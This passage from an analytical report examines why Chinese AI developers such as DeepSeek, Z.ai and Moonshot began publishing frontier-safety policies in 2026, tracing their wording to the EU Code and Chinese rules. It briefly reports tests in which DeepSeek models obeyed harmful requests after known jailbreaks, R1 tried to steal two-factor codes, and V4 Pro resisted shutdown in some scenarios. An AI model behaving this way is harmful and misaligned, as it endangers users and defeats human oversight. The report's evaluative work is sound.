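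Company statements that autumn often support this. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong in November that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological abilities, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek co-wrote a paper that called the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy". *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* gives the growing autonomy of models and version 3.0 as the two reasons for the change in Chinese attitudes.

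Companies' earlier statements do not fit the view that companies were reacting mainly to what their own models could do. Huawei signed the AIIA pledge in December 2024, long before its chairman doubted that Chinese developers had encountered the risks. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments when its models were well behind the best.

A narrower explanation is that companies speak after something goes wrong, but DeepSeek's record is poor evidence for it. In autumn 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests in which DeepSeek models complied with 95% to 100% of harmful requests when testers used publicly known jailbreaks, compared with 5% to 12% for American models. In a separate test, DeepSeek's R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of cases, compared with 4% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable,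 Finds NIST-Backed Study*. About two months later, DeepSeek released V3.2 without publishing safety tests, and its policy came fourteen months after the criticism. The US Commerce Secretary had used the findings to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so DeepSeek may have dismissed them as trade politics, which would be harder to do with criticism from a group in Beijing.

Moonshot and Tencent announced limits soon after incidents of their own, but the limits did not address what had gone wrong. Mindgard had found that Kimi models would discuss biological weapons and assassinations, while Moonshot's limits, announced 24 days after its reply to the BBC, concerned hacking. In October, Tencent disclosed that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways, including to seek information from an Alibaba mapping service. It then limited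 Hy4's training on hacking, which would not obviously prevent such browsing, and separately promised to tighten control over agents' internet access. The attack on Hugging Face and the Commerce Ministry's draft both concerned hacking, so they are more likely to have prompted the limits.

Capability rose and officials became more vocal between the releases of K3 and K3.1 Pro, so comparing the two models cannot separate these causes. This is true even though the same company released both within 100 days and the reports mention no limits on the first. The version of K3.1 without safeguards scored at least 9.5 points above K3 on Moonshot's benchmark.

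It would also help to know when a model counts as dangerous. CNAS (2026) assesses seven leading Chinese developers and argues for judging what their systems can do, not only how far they trail American ones. Moonshot's stated aim depends on where the frontier is. A company that measures risk relative to the frontier may say nothing about a fairly dangerous model if a competitor has already released a more dangerous one.

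Z.ai's conduct in August 2026 is the best evidence for capability as a cause. During the staged release of GLM-5.3, it warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights. The warnings came before version 3.0 and about two months before the Commerce Ministry published its draft, so neither could have prompted them unless Z.ai had advance notice. Xi's speech is a possible cause, but it was about human control in general, while Z.ai's precautions addressed something its model could already do. Z.ai's promise at Seoul two years earlier cannot have had the same cause, so even one company's statements may need more than one explanation.

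## Wording: where the language comes from

Dates alone can't show what DeepSeek was responding to, because too many events fell close together in late 2026. Wording gives another kind of evidence. If two texts share an unusual phrase, whoever drafted the later one had probably read the earlier one, or something based on it. Two Chinese documents, the AIIA pledge and DeepSeek's release policy, are detailed enough to check this way. The other developers have published much less.

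### The AIIA pledge beside the Seoul commitments

The table compares the English text of the pledge from the China AI Industry Alliance with the Seoul text in AGORA.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA pledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external teams look for "severe and novel threats" | Red-teaming experts test models before release or update | Kept, without the severe threats |
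| Transparency | Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Report capabilities, limitations and suitable fields; tell the public about risks | Kept |
| Safety organisation | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Name a leader and set up specialised teams | Kept, slightly more concrete |
| Risk management | Assess risks across the model's life cycle | Manage risks across the life cycle | Kept |
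| Social benefit | Use frontier AI on the world's greatest challenges | Use AI on society's most pressing challenges | Kept |
| Risk thresholds | Set the point where a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain it and give examples | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" | Reduced to a phrase |
| Promise to stop | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | None | Dropped |
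| Outsiders | Encourage third parties to report flaws; explain what part governments and civil society play | Accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" | Mostly dropped |
| AI-generated content | Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | None | Dropped |
| Training and user data | None | Detect data poisoning, encrypt data, protect trade secrets and privacy | Added |
| Infrastructure | Protect unreleased weights from theft and insiders | Monitor hardware and software, run penetration tests, plan for incidents | Widened, but with no mention of weights |
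| Open source | None | Adopt "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" | Added |

Some of the matching rows are less similar than they seem. Signers of the pledge promise to prioritize testing large models' understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and their performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could do all of that without asking a model anything about pathogens. The closest the signers come to frontier risk is a promise to research "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

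The line on AI-generated content is probably missing because the CAC had published draft labelling rules in September 2024, and companies had little reason to promise voluntarily what the law would soon require.

Singer's inference that Seoul inspired the pledge is plausible but weaker than the table makes it look. Red-teaming, the report on capabilities and limitations, and the line about great challenges all appear in one paragraph of the Seoul text, a list of "current best practices" placed before the numbered commitments. That list closely follows the voluntary commitments that seven American companies made at the White House in July 2023, which included a promise to help address "society's greatest challenges". CAICT's drafters could have taken these items from the White House text, or from any company policy that repeated it. They left out the system of thresholds, which is the distinctive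 part of the Seoul text. Translators may also have used familiar English phrases for the Chinese text, which would make the two documents look more alike than they are.

CAICT almost certainly chose to leave out thresholds, since its staff knew the American frameworks that use them. Singer suggests that red lines would have looked too restrictive to Beijing at the time. Alternatively, CAICT may have had nobody to refer the companies to for advice on where to set a threshold.

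Most of the official vocabulary is in the preamble. "High-level safety" in support of "high-quality development" is a stock phrase of the Chinese leadership, and "people-centered" comes from Xi's 2023 initiative. The commitments themselves read more like Western corporate practice, with added duties on data and infrastructure, which Chinese cybersecurity officials have long cared about.

### How DeepSeek classifies a model

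DeepSeek's document is a 12-page summary of an internal policy. The most detailed account is by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a report from the technology site Zhidongxi. DeepSeek takes each candidate model through these steps:

1. Test the model in each of the four risk areas. DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question is there because a model that can deceive people differs from one that is inclined to, as 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains for the business newspaper Yicai.
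2. Compare it with its competitors. In each area the model is at level L1 if it trails the strongest open-weight model, L2 if it matches or beats that model, and L3 if it matches or beats the frontier set.
3. For L2 and L3, carry out a red-line analysis, which asks how close the model's remaining risk comes to a level that DeepSeek would not accept.
4. Estimate the remaining risk. DeepSeek records its severity, its likelihood, the uncertainty and where it comes from, the model's marginal contribution (the harm it adds to what existing models already allow) and its cumulative contribution.
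5. Decide separately for the online service and for the weights.

The levels therefore set the amount of scrutiny, and the red lines determine whether DeepSeek may publish the weights.

An L1 model needs only routine checks. At L2, DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly, preferring those that still work after someone has downloaded the model, and must consider a staged release. An L3 model needs a documented margin of safety below the red line.

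An ethics committee must approve the release of weights at L2 and L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Some members build and sell the models, so the committee is not independent of those who want to release them.

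Suppose DeepSeek scores a new model from 0 to 100 in each area, with higher scores for more dangerous abilities. All the numbers are invented.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Strongest frontier model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 82 | 71 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 62 | 64 | 70 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 58 | 50 | 66 | L2 |

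DeepSeek could probably still offer this model on its website, where it can filter requests and block accounts. But if the model helps amateurs break into hospital networks once the filters are off, there is no margin to document, and the weights stay private. DeepSeek might then train a version without the offending data, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. If that version scored 74 on cyberattacks, it would drop to L2, and the committee could approve it.

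The model's level could also change without retraining. If a competitor published an open-weight model that scored 85 on cyberattacks, DeepSeek's original model would drop from L3 to L1 in that area, even though its hacking ability would be the same. DeepSeek would still record the cumulative contribution, which might make it hesitate, but the strict condition would no longer apply.

The tests with online protections switched off are also limited, because they remove only what TechNode calls "service-level safeguards". The model's trained refusals would presumably remain, and someone with the weights can train those away. The framework that Z.ai staff wrote with Concordia AI is stricter on this point, because its tests cover that kind of retraining.

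### The risk areas match the EU Code

According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, DeepSeek notes that people usually call these dangers "systemic risks" or "frontier risks", and then uses "systemic risk" throughout. DeepSeek attributes them to models' "high-impact dual-use capabilities".

This is close to the language of the EU's AI Act, which defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU Code of Practice, explains that in practice this means abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Seoul signatories wrote about "severe risks" and did not use "systemic". In Chinese official language, "systemic risk" usually concerns finance.

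An appendix to the Code lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's four areas also match this list, except that they leave out radiological and nuclear harm.

The definitions are even closer. In 刘's paraphrase, DeepSeek describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably guide, modify or shut down a model. The Code also uses "reliably", with the phrase "direct, modify, or shut down". DeepSeek describes manipulation as changing people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale through persuasion and deception, and the Code uses the same four terms. Both texts also discuss lowering the barrier to entry for malicious actors. So many parallels in a few lines of a newspaper report are unlikely to be a coincidence.

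DeepSeek's procedure adds some support for a link to the Code. Signatories examine models' propensities as well as their capabilities, estimate both the likelihood and the severity of harm, build safety margins into their risk tiers and proceed only if the risk is acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). DeepSeek does each of these in some form. Its model cards also follow much of the Code's documentation form, covering name, version, release date and provider, architecture and size, licence and distribution, intended uses, and training data, though 程's list lacks the form's entry on energy and computing power. Signatories may have to publish a summary of their framework, and DeepSeek published one.

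DeepSeek didn't copy everything. Under the Code, companies must estimate when their models will reach the next risk tier and send their framework to the EU's AI Office, and neither duty appears in accounts of DeepSeek's policy. DeepSeek also sets its levels by comparison with competitors, while the Code's signatories are supposed to define tiers by measurable abilities, tendencies or risk estimates. The comparison with competitors may be DeepSeek's own idea, and it suits a company that has usually released models a little behind the frontier.

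DeepSeek may have got the European wording through Concordia AI. Eight days before the policy appeared, Concordia AI released a safety evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which also has "systemic risk" in its title. According to Concordia AI, DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation for a fee agreed in advance but did not review, revise or veto the findings. The evaluation covered the same dangers as DeepSeek's policy. According to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*, it found that V4 Pro had limited ability to copy itself or deceive its makers but resisted shutdown in some scenarios. Báo Mới also reports that Concordia AI has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei.

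If the Code's terms reached DeepSeek this way, Chinese experts did bring in a foreign idea, as the third explanation predicts, but they passed it directly to a company rather than through an official text.

### The committee and the safeguards match Chinese texts

The seven-member minimum for DeepSeek's ethics committee comes from Chinese rules, not European ones. China's trial measures on science and technology ethics review, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued in 2023, require an ethics committee to have at least seven members, with one chair and some vice-chairs. They apply to organisations in AI and other fields whose research touches on ethically sensitive areas. DeepSeek's committee has the same structure, and its name adds "artificial intelligence" to the official term.

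The measures require some members from outside the organisation, while DeepSeek invites external experts "when necessary", so its committee seems to fall short in this one respect. DeepSeek may have set up the committee mainly to satisfy the ethics rules and then given it the job of approving weights.

The wording of the section on safeguards also resembles Chinese policy language. DeepSeek calls the first layer of protection the model's "endogenous safety" (内生安全). Since version 1.0 of the Governance Framework, TC260 has used the same adjective for risks that arise from the technology itself. DeepSeek also promises to check the sources of its training data, clean the data and use high-quality labelled examples, which are familiar duties under China's content-safety standards.

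One of those Chinese standards, on generative AI safety, lists DeepSeek among its drafting organisations, along with Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant and iFlytek, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Phrases that appear in both a standard and a company policy may therefore have started with the company.

Loss of control is the hardest element to trace, because by December 2026 it appeared in both foreign and Chinese texts. Version 3.0 of the Governance Framework, which *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* treats as a cause of DeepSeek's policy, warns about models that resist shutdown, and DeepSeek's definition includes shutdown. But the Code had the whole definition fourteen months before version 3.0, so TC260 is unlikely to be the source. Version 3.0 could still have made DeepSeek more willing to publish the definition. The Chinese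 term 失控 does not help identify the source, because it is the ordinary translation of "loss of control" and Xi used it too.

DeepSeek's statement that it bases its red lines on expert judgement and international discussion comes from the same Bulgarian article. Neither 程 nor 刘 quotes it, but it is compatible with 程's claim that DeepSeek draws on current research at the forefront of the industry for its red-line analysis. DeepSeek's statement is about the red lines, not the levels, which depend on competitors' models. It probably means that the red lines are not numerical. 程 lists how to quantify the safety margin among the problems still to solve.

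A company eager to show obedience could easily have cited the Governance Framework. DeepSeek may have done so elsewhere in the 12-page document, but none of the press accounts mentions it. Both 程 and 刘 discuss the policy alongside recent announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the other four companies have published

Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Z.ai have published less text to compare, and some of it is available only in news reports in other languages, so a translator may have chosen the key term.

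Alibaba said it trained Qwen4-Max against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. This is the standard Western grouping and order. TC260's 2025 list starts with nuclear weapons and adds missiles, which follows Chinese arms-control usage. However, the president of CAICT had already used the Western list at the World AI Conference in July 2025, so Alibaba could have taken it from a Chinese source. The principles of reliability and human oversight that Alibaba gave Mint are too common to trace to a source.

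Tencent's description of its safety framework, which covers data, algorithms and operations, is closer to Chinese policy language. Version 1.0 of the Governance Framework sorts AI's inherent risks into those of models and algorithms, data, and systems. Tencent's conduct looks more international than its wording. Báo Mới reports that before releasing Hy4's weights, Tencent had the model assessed by Fangcun AI and by Alice, a start-up with Israeli and American roots.

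Moonshot has no known safety framework. Its wish not to extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability rests on the idea of marginal risk, which Western debates about open models have relied on for years. DeepSeek's L3 uses a similar comparison with the best existing systems. The Commerce Ministry's draft export ban also singles out "world-leading" models. Moonshot may have been echoing the ministry, or both may have faced the same question about what publishing weights adds.

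Z.ai is the only one of the four that signed a text containing thresholds. The open-weight framework its staff co-wrote draws on both TC260 and the EU Code, but Z.ai has no known policy of its own, so it is unclear which of the two the company follows when it decides on a release. One of its practices, staged release, may have spread, since by December DeepSeek was promising to consider it at L2.

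### Why borrowed words do not show motive

DeepSeek's sources are fairly clear from its wording. The risks and much of the method resemble the EU Code, while the committee and some of the safeguards resemble Chinese rules. The wording can't show that DeepSeek was trying to please Brussels and Beijing in those proportions.

A company that needs a safety policy quickly will look for a good template, no matter who asked for the policy. The EU Code is long, public and detailed, and China has no equivalent for companies. If a Chinese official had told DeepSeek in October to write down its release rules, its staff might well have consulted the Code.

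European wording in a company's safety statement is only weak evidence of a foreign motive. Suppose a mainly foreign motive and a mainly domestic one start out equally likely. Suppose also that European wording would appear 80% of the time if the motive were foreign, and 50% of the time if it were domestic, because the Code is such a convenient template. Finding the wording then raises the probability of a foreign motive from 50% to about 62%. These figures are guesses, but the shift would be large only if a company answering to Beijing were very unlikely to borrow from Europe.

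The same caution applies to Party language. The AIIA pledge would have opened with "high-quality development" whether its drafters were worried about frontier risk or copying Seoul for appearances.

If DeepSeek was already testing its models for frontier risks in September 2025, as the South China Morning Post reported, we don't need the Code or version 3.0 to explain why it started to worry about these risks, only why it began to write about them in public. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, attribute the earlier secrecy to Beijing's caution about such information. They describe the same tests as concerning "public safety and social stability", which sounds much more like content safety. On this account, DeepSeek was not confident in 2025 that it could speak publicly, and Beijing could have given it that confidence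 in 2026 without supplying any of the wording.

Better evidence about motive would have to come from outside the documents:

- Drafting dates. If DeepSeek had a complete draft by August 2026, neither version 3.0 nor the export ban could have prompted it. The date on which it hired Concordia AI would also help.
- Requests. A letter from the CAC or MIIT asking for release rules would support the Beijing explanation. A questionnaire from a European customer or an investor would support the foreign one.
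- Later editions. TC260 has revised its framework every year, and the Code's chairs have recommended reviewing theirs about every two. If the two come to disagree about a risk, DeepSeek's next version may show which one it is following.
- Conflicting duties. Under the Code, companies report serious incidents to European regulators, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected. Z.ai has said that its vulnerability findings will go through Chinese state databases. A company that discovered a serious flaw would have to decide whom to tell first.
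- Costly choices. A company that kept a popular L3 model private while officials were urging open release, and while no foreign customer had asked about safety, would be hard to explain by either kind of outside pressure.

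## Differences between companies: foreign investors, customers and regulators

Every large Chinese developer can read Xi's speeches and TC260's catalogues, but the developers differ a lot in how much they depend on foreign investors, customers and regulators. ByteDance earns billions from TikTok, while Baidu does most of its business in China. If foreign pressure drives safety statements, the companies under more of it should make more statements, or make promises that restrict them more. If Beijing drives the statements, exposure abroad should make little difference.

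The table covers the nine main developers. Columns two to four describe exposure abroad, and the rest record safety statements up to early December 2026. The entries on ownership and revenue are rough, because ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and 01.AI are private and do not publish full accounts.

| Company | Foreign shareholders | Stock listing | Revenue abroad | AIIA pledge | Seoul commitments | Safety framework for frontier risk | Published results on frontier risk |
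|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Many | New York, Hong Kong | Large | Yes | No | None known | Own claims for Qwen4-Max |
| Tencent | Many; the Dutch group Prosus is the largest holder | Hong Kong | Large, mainly games | Yes | No | None known | None known; outsiders assessed Hy4 |
| Baidu | Many | New York, Hong Kong | Small | Yes | No | None known | None known |
| ByteDance | Majority, by TikTok's account | None | Large | Yes, through its cloud unit | No | None known | None known |
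| DeepSeek | None known | None | Small, with many foreign users | Yes | No | Yes | Concordia AI's evaluation of V4 Pro |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Few | Hong Kong | Small but growing | Yes | Yes | None known | Own cyber claims for GLM-5.3 |
| Moonshot | Few known | None known | Substantial | No | No | None known | Hacking benchmark for K3.1 Pro |
| MiniMax | Some | Hong Kong | Most of its revenue | Yes | Yes | None known | None known |
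| 01.AI | Few known | None | Small | Yes | Yes | None known | None known |

Foreigners own large parts of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. None of these four signed at Seoul, and none has a known framework for frontier risk. All three Chinese signatures and the only known framework came from the five start-ups. Foreign ownership, if it is related to such statements at all, is associated with fewer of them.

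Foreign revenue is little better as a predictor. MiniMax earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, according to its prospectus. It signed the Seoul commitments but never published the framework it promised in them. ByteDance did not sign, though it has far more money at stake abroad.

### Investors and listing documents

The best hint that foreign investors influence safety statements comes from Zhipu. Around the time it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, press reports said that Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, was joining a funding round worth about $400 million. Signing may have helped Zhipu with foreign investors, but neither Zhipu nor Prosperity7 has linked the two events, and an oil company's venture fund has no obvious reason to press Zhipu about biological weapons.

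Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026. Both discussed AI safety in their prospectuses, but this is weak evidence that investors wanted them to. A prospectus must describe the risks of buying the shares, and directors can face claims if it misleads. A company therefore has a legal reason to mention that its models could cause harm, even if no investor has asked. The same liability discourages firm promises. If a company pledged in its prospectus to hold back any model above a certain threshold and then released one, its shareholders would have grounds to sue.

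Zhipu's listing does not seem to have produced a safety framework either. In December 2025, while preparing to sell shares, the company indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risk, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. Seven months later, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave it an F for existential safety.

Baidu has been listed in New York since 2005 and Alibaba since 2014. If foreign shareholders reliably prompted companies to make statements on frontier risk, these two should have made them early. Both file annual reports with the US securities regulator, in which they must disclose risks to the company and its shares. A terrorist's use of Alibaba's Qwen models would matter there because it could lead to lawsuits, sanctions or a ban. Alibaba can meet this requirement without saying which models it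 would refuse to release. Asia Financial reports that the company still had no public safety framework in December 2025.

There is no public record of a foreign investor asking any of the nine companies for a policy on frontier risk, though investors may have asked in private. Some large funds have general expectations about AI, such as the views on responsible AI that Norway's sovereign wealth fund published in 2023. But these apply to companies of every kind, and a company can meet them by publishing a page on privacy and bias. American investors, who hear the most about frontier risk at home, have also lost much of their access. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have banned or restricted many new American investments in private Chinese developers of advanced models.

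DeepSeek, by contrast, has no known foreign shareholders, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls it. If investors were the main source of pressure, DeepSeek should be one of the companies on the list that say the least about safety. It was still fairly quiet in late 2025, when Transformer found no safety tests in the documentation for V3.2. A year later it was the only one of the nine with a framework.

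DeepSeek has also published a result that makes it look bad. *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, an article in the China Media Project's newsletter Lingua Sinica, reports that DeepSeek's technical papers contain a figure showing that users could jailbreak its model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards) up to three times as often as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate risk control system solved the problem, but the China Media Project's testers still obtained instructions for making anthrax and fentanyl from DeepSeek-R1 with an old trick that OpenAI had blocked long ago. The figure appeared deep in a technical paper, so it probably did the company little harm, but it would not have helped DeepSeek appeal to investors.

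Founder control may make costly promises easier. Liang can delay a model without explaining the lost sales to outside shareholders, but no outside shareholder can hold him to the policy if he changes his mind.

### What foreign customers ask for

Foreign demand for Chinese models grew quickly in 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's models on the American platform OpenRouter by early July, and it cost roughly a sixth as much to run as closed American models, according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released on 17 October, became the most-used model on OpenRouter within a week, Geo News reported, citing Fangcun's study. DeepSeek therefore has plenty of exposure to foreign customers, though it has no foreign shareholders.

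These customers mostly care about price and control. In a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, the legal writer Zhang Ying (2026) cites an Estonian company that cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. She also describes a political reason for choosing Chinese models. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's leading models, and Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide. European companies noticed that a foreign supplier could cut them off overnight. Downloadable Chinese models became more attractive because companies can run them on their own hardware, where the supplier can't switch them off.

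The main worry that Geo News reports is data security, which has kept American banks and cybersecurity companies from using Chinese models more widely. Publishing the weights addresses this worry well, because customers can then keep their data on their own systems. Exame also lists the ability to run a model independently as one of the attractions of Chinese technology. Such buyers would gain little from a promise to withhold weights, and some would lose. Customer pressure therefore discourages companies from making that promise, the safety statement that would require the most sacrifice from them.

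Larger customers could have a different effect. Siemens has built Qwen into software that manages industrial products, and a company like that has lawyers who read the EU's rules. Those rules require developers to tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. Such customers could be why a developer publishes a more complete model card, but they are less likely to be why it sets a red line on cyberattacks.

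### The EU's powers and the first requests

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Unlike foreign investors and customers, it can fine companies that break the rules, and it can also cut off their access to the EU market. The Commission added 38 people to its AI Office, and KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report, gives DeepSeek as an example of the companies the new staff will monitor.

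A company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for failings such as inadequate safeguards, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). For a start-up with annual revenue of €100 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, or 15% of revenue. For a group with revenue of €100 billion, it is €3 billion, or 3%. The start-up risks a larger share of its revenue, though it may also find it easier to leave Europe.

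Developers cannot avoid these rules by publishing their weights. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. Zhang writes that the EU applies the systemic-risk duties to models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. DeepSeek's R1 has a transition period because it came out before the rules took effect in August 2025, whereas Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has none.

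On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Accounts differ on what it asked. Arab48 says that the Commission is reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal commentary, describes two separate sets of requests:

- More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. They had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.
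- An unknown number of companies received questions about model safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the German news agency dpa in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests for information. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law. Virkkunen did not name the Chinese companies, and it is unclear which questions they had to answer. A company that receives only the copyright questions has no new reason to write about biological weapons. If the Chinese companies were in that group, they had also gone a year without publishing a summary that the law required, which would suggest that the EU's deadlines had little effect on them.

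None of the nine appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories to the EU Code of Practice in August 2025, and there is no sign that any has joined since. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Chinese developers also did not sign a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by early August 2026. The computer maker Lenovo was the only Chinese-funded signatory that Zhang could name.

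Zhang suspects that the companies feel trapped. If they sign EU codes and promote open weights in Europe, Beijing may restrict exports of their best models sooner. If they don't sign, they face case-by-case scrutiny from Brussels. This is a reasonable explanation for not signing the Code of Practice, under which companies share details of their safety work with a foreign regulator. It works less well for the code on AI-generated content, because Chinese law already requires labels on such content and signing would have added very little to their obligations. The companies seem to have been reluctant to make any formal commitment to Brussels, even a minor one.

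Of the companies' safety statements, DeepSeek's policy is the most likely to have been prompted by a foreign regulator. It came 96 days after the EU's requests, and much of it resembles the Code. If the AI Office had asked DeepSeek how it manages systemic risk, a 12-page policy with four risk areas would have been a sensible reply. But DeepSeek may have written it for other readers, since accounts of the policy do not mention the EU. The Commission could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the names of the companies it wrote to.

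### Safety results for 31 of 857 models

A company can answer a regulator in private. Outsiders can only check what it publishes, and SemiAnalysis tried to count this for nine Chinese developers. Its nine are the companies in the table above, except that it has StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, in place of 01.AI. According to Arab48's summary of the method and The Indian Express, the researchers worked as follows:

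1. They listed 857 models that the companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Of these, 741 were for products and 116 for research.
2. They recorded when each model appeared, under what licence, and whether its weights were available.
3. They searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a specific safety result, either a number or a substantive finding. Harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals and dangerous abilities all counted as subjects.
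4. They ignored general claims that a company had trained or tested a model for safety, and they did not extend a flagship model's result to its smaller versions.

They found results for 31 models, but only nine had results available by launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 presumably had disclosures too vague to count as results.

The definition requires detailed results but accepts a wide range of safety topics, so a published score for toxic language counts as much as a test of whether a model helps with pathogens. The 3.6% therefore includes content safety, and the share of models with results on frontier risk can be no higher. No frontier text model in the count had published tests in all three main areas of frontier risk. Concordia AI later evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in all three, but the model was already public.

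The counting method makes the share look low. The count starts in 2021, before most people had heard of frontier risk, and ends before the four announcements of autumn 2026. It also treats every size and version as a separate model. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some major launches, but counting all their variants since 2021 would lower their share too.

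SemiAnalysis also warned against using each company's share to rank safety, because companies name and divide their models differently. In July 2025, CAICT evaluated 15 models, two from DeepSeek, four from Zhipu and nine from Alibaba, according to ChinAI. If each company had published full results for one flagship model and nothing for the others, DeepSeek's share would have been 50%, Zhipu's 25% and Alibaba's 11%, even though all three had behaved in the same way.

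The same CAICT tests support the other main caveat, that companies may test in private. CAICT rated one of the 15 models as a controllable risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk, which leaves two for some other category. It left most of the results anonymous. So the Chinese companies' models undergo more testing than SemiAnalysis could count, and the 31 published results measure the companies' willingness to disclose.

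Publishing safety results is almost entirely voluntary. SemiAnalysis notes that China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess or publish what a frontier model could do. Neither Beijing's signals nor foreign attention has been enough to make companies publish results. The share of models with published results is still low after two editions of the Governance Framework, and companies with customers all over the world have left 813 models without any safety disclosure.

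### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

Unlike the SemiAnalysis count, the institute's July 2026 index allows a comparison with foreign companies. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public evidence and a survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Only three of the nine are Chinese. The table shows them beside the highest-ranked company and the two other companies that failed overall.

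| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

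Z.ai and Alibaba are practically tied, with scores of 0.88 and 0.87 on a scale that runs up to 4.3. One signed at Seoul and the other did not. One is a start-up with a recent Hong Kong listing, and the other has had American shareholders for over a decade. If either the Seoul signature or the foreign shareholders made a large difference to safety practice, it doesn't show here. (The two could also cancel each other out.)

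Both Chinese companies did best on current harms, where their C- beat Meta's D- and the Fs that xAI and Mistral received. This is the area closest to what Chinese law demands. In the previous edition (December 2025), reviewers praised Beijing's binding rules on content labels and incident reporting, and said these gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" on some indicators than Western ones. The two companies got their lowest grades on frontier risk, where Chinese law demands little. This pattern is what one would expect if official requirements determine what Chinese companies do more than vague official encouragement does.

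Mistral is French and signed the Code of Practice, so it is more exposed to EU regulation than any other company in the index, but it came last. The reviewers stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, two months before the EU could impose fines, so its grade is weak evidence of what enforcement might achieve. It does suggest that signing the code made little visible difference before then.

DeepSeek's overall grade fell from D to F between the two editions. It had not answered the institute's survey. Within six months of the evidence deadline, it had published a release policy and commissioned an outside evaluation, so its F for safety frameworks is already out of date. Either DeepSeek changed faster than an annual or half-yearly index could record, or it had already been working on a policy that it chose not to mention to the reviewers.

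### Does exposure abroad go with costlier statements?

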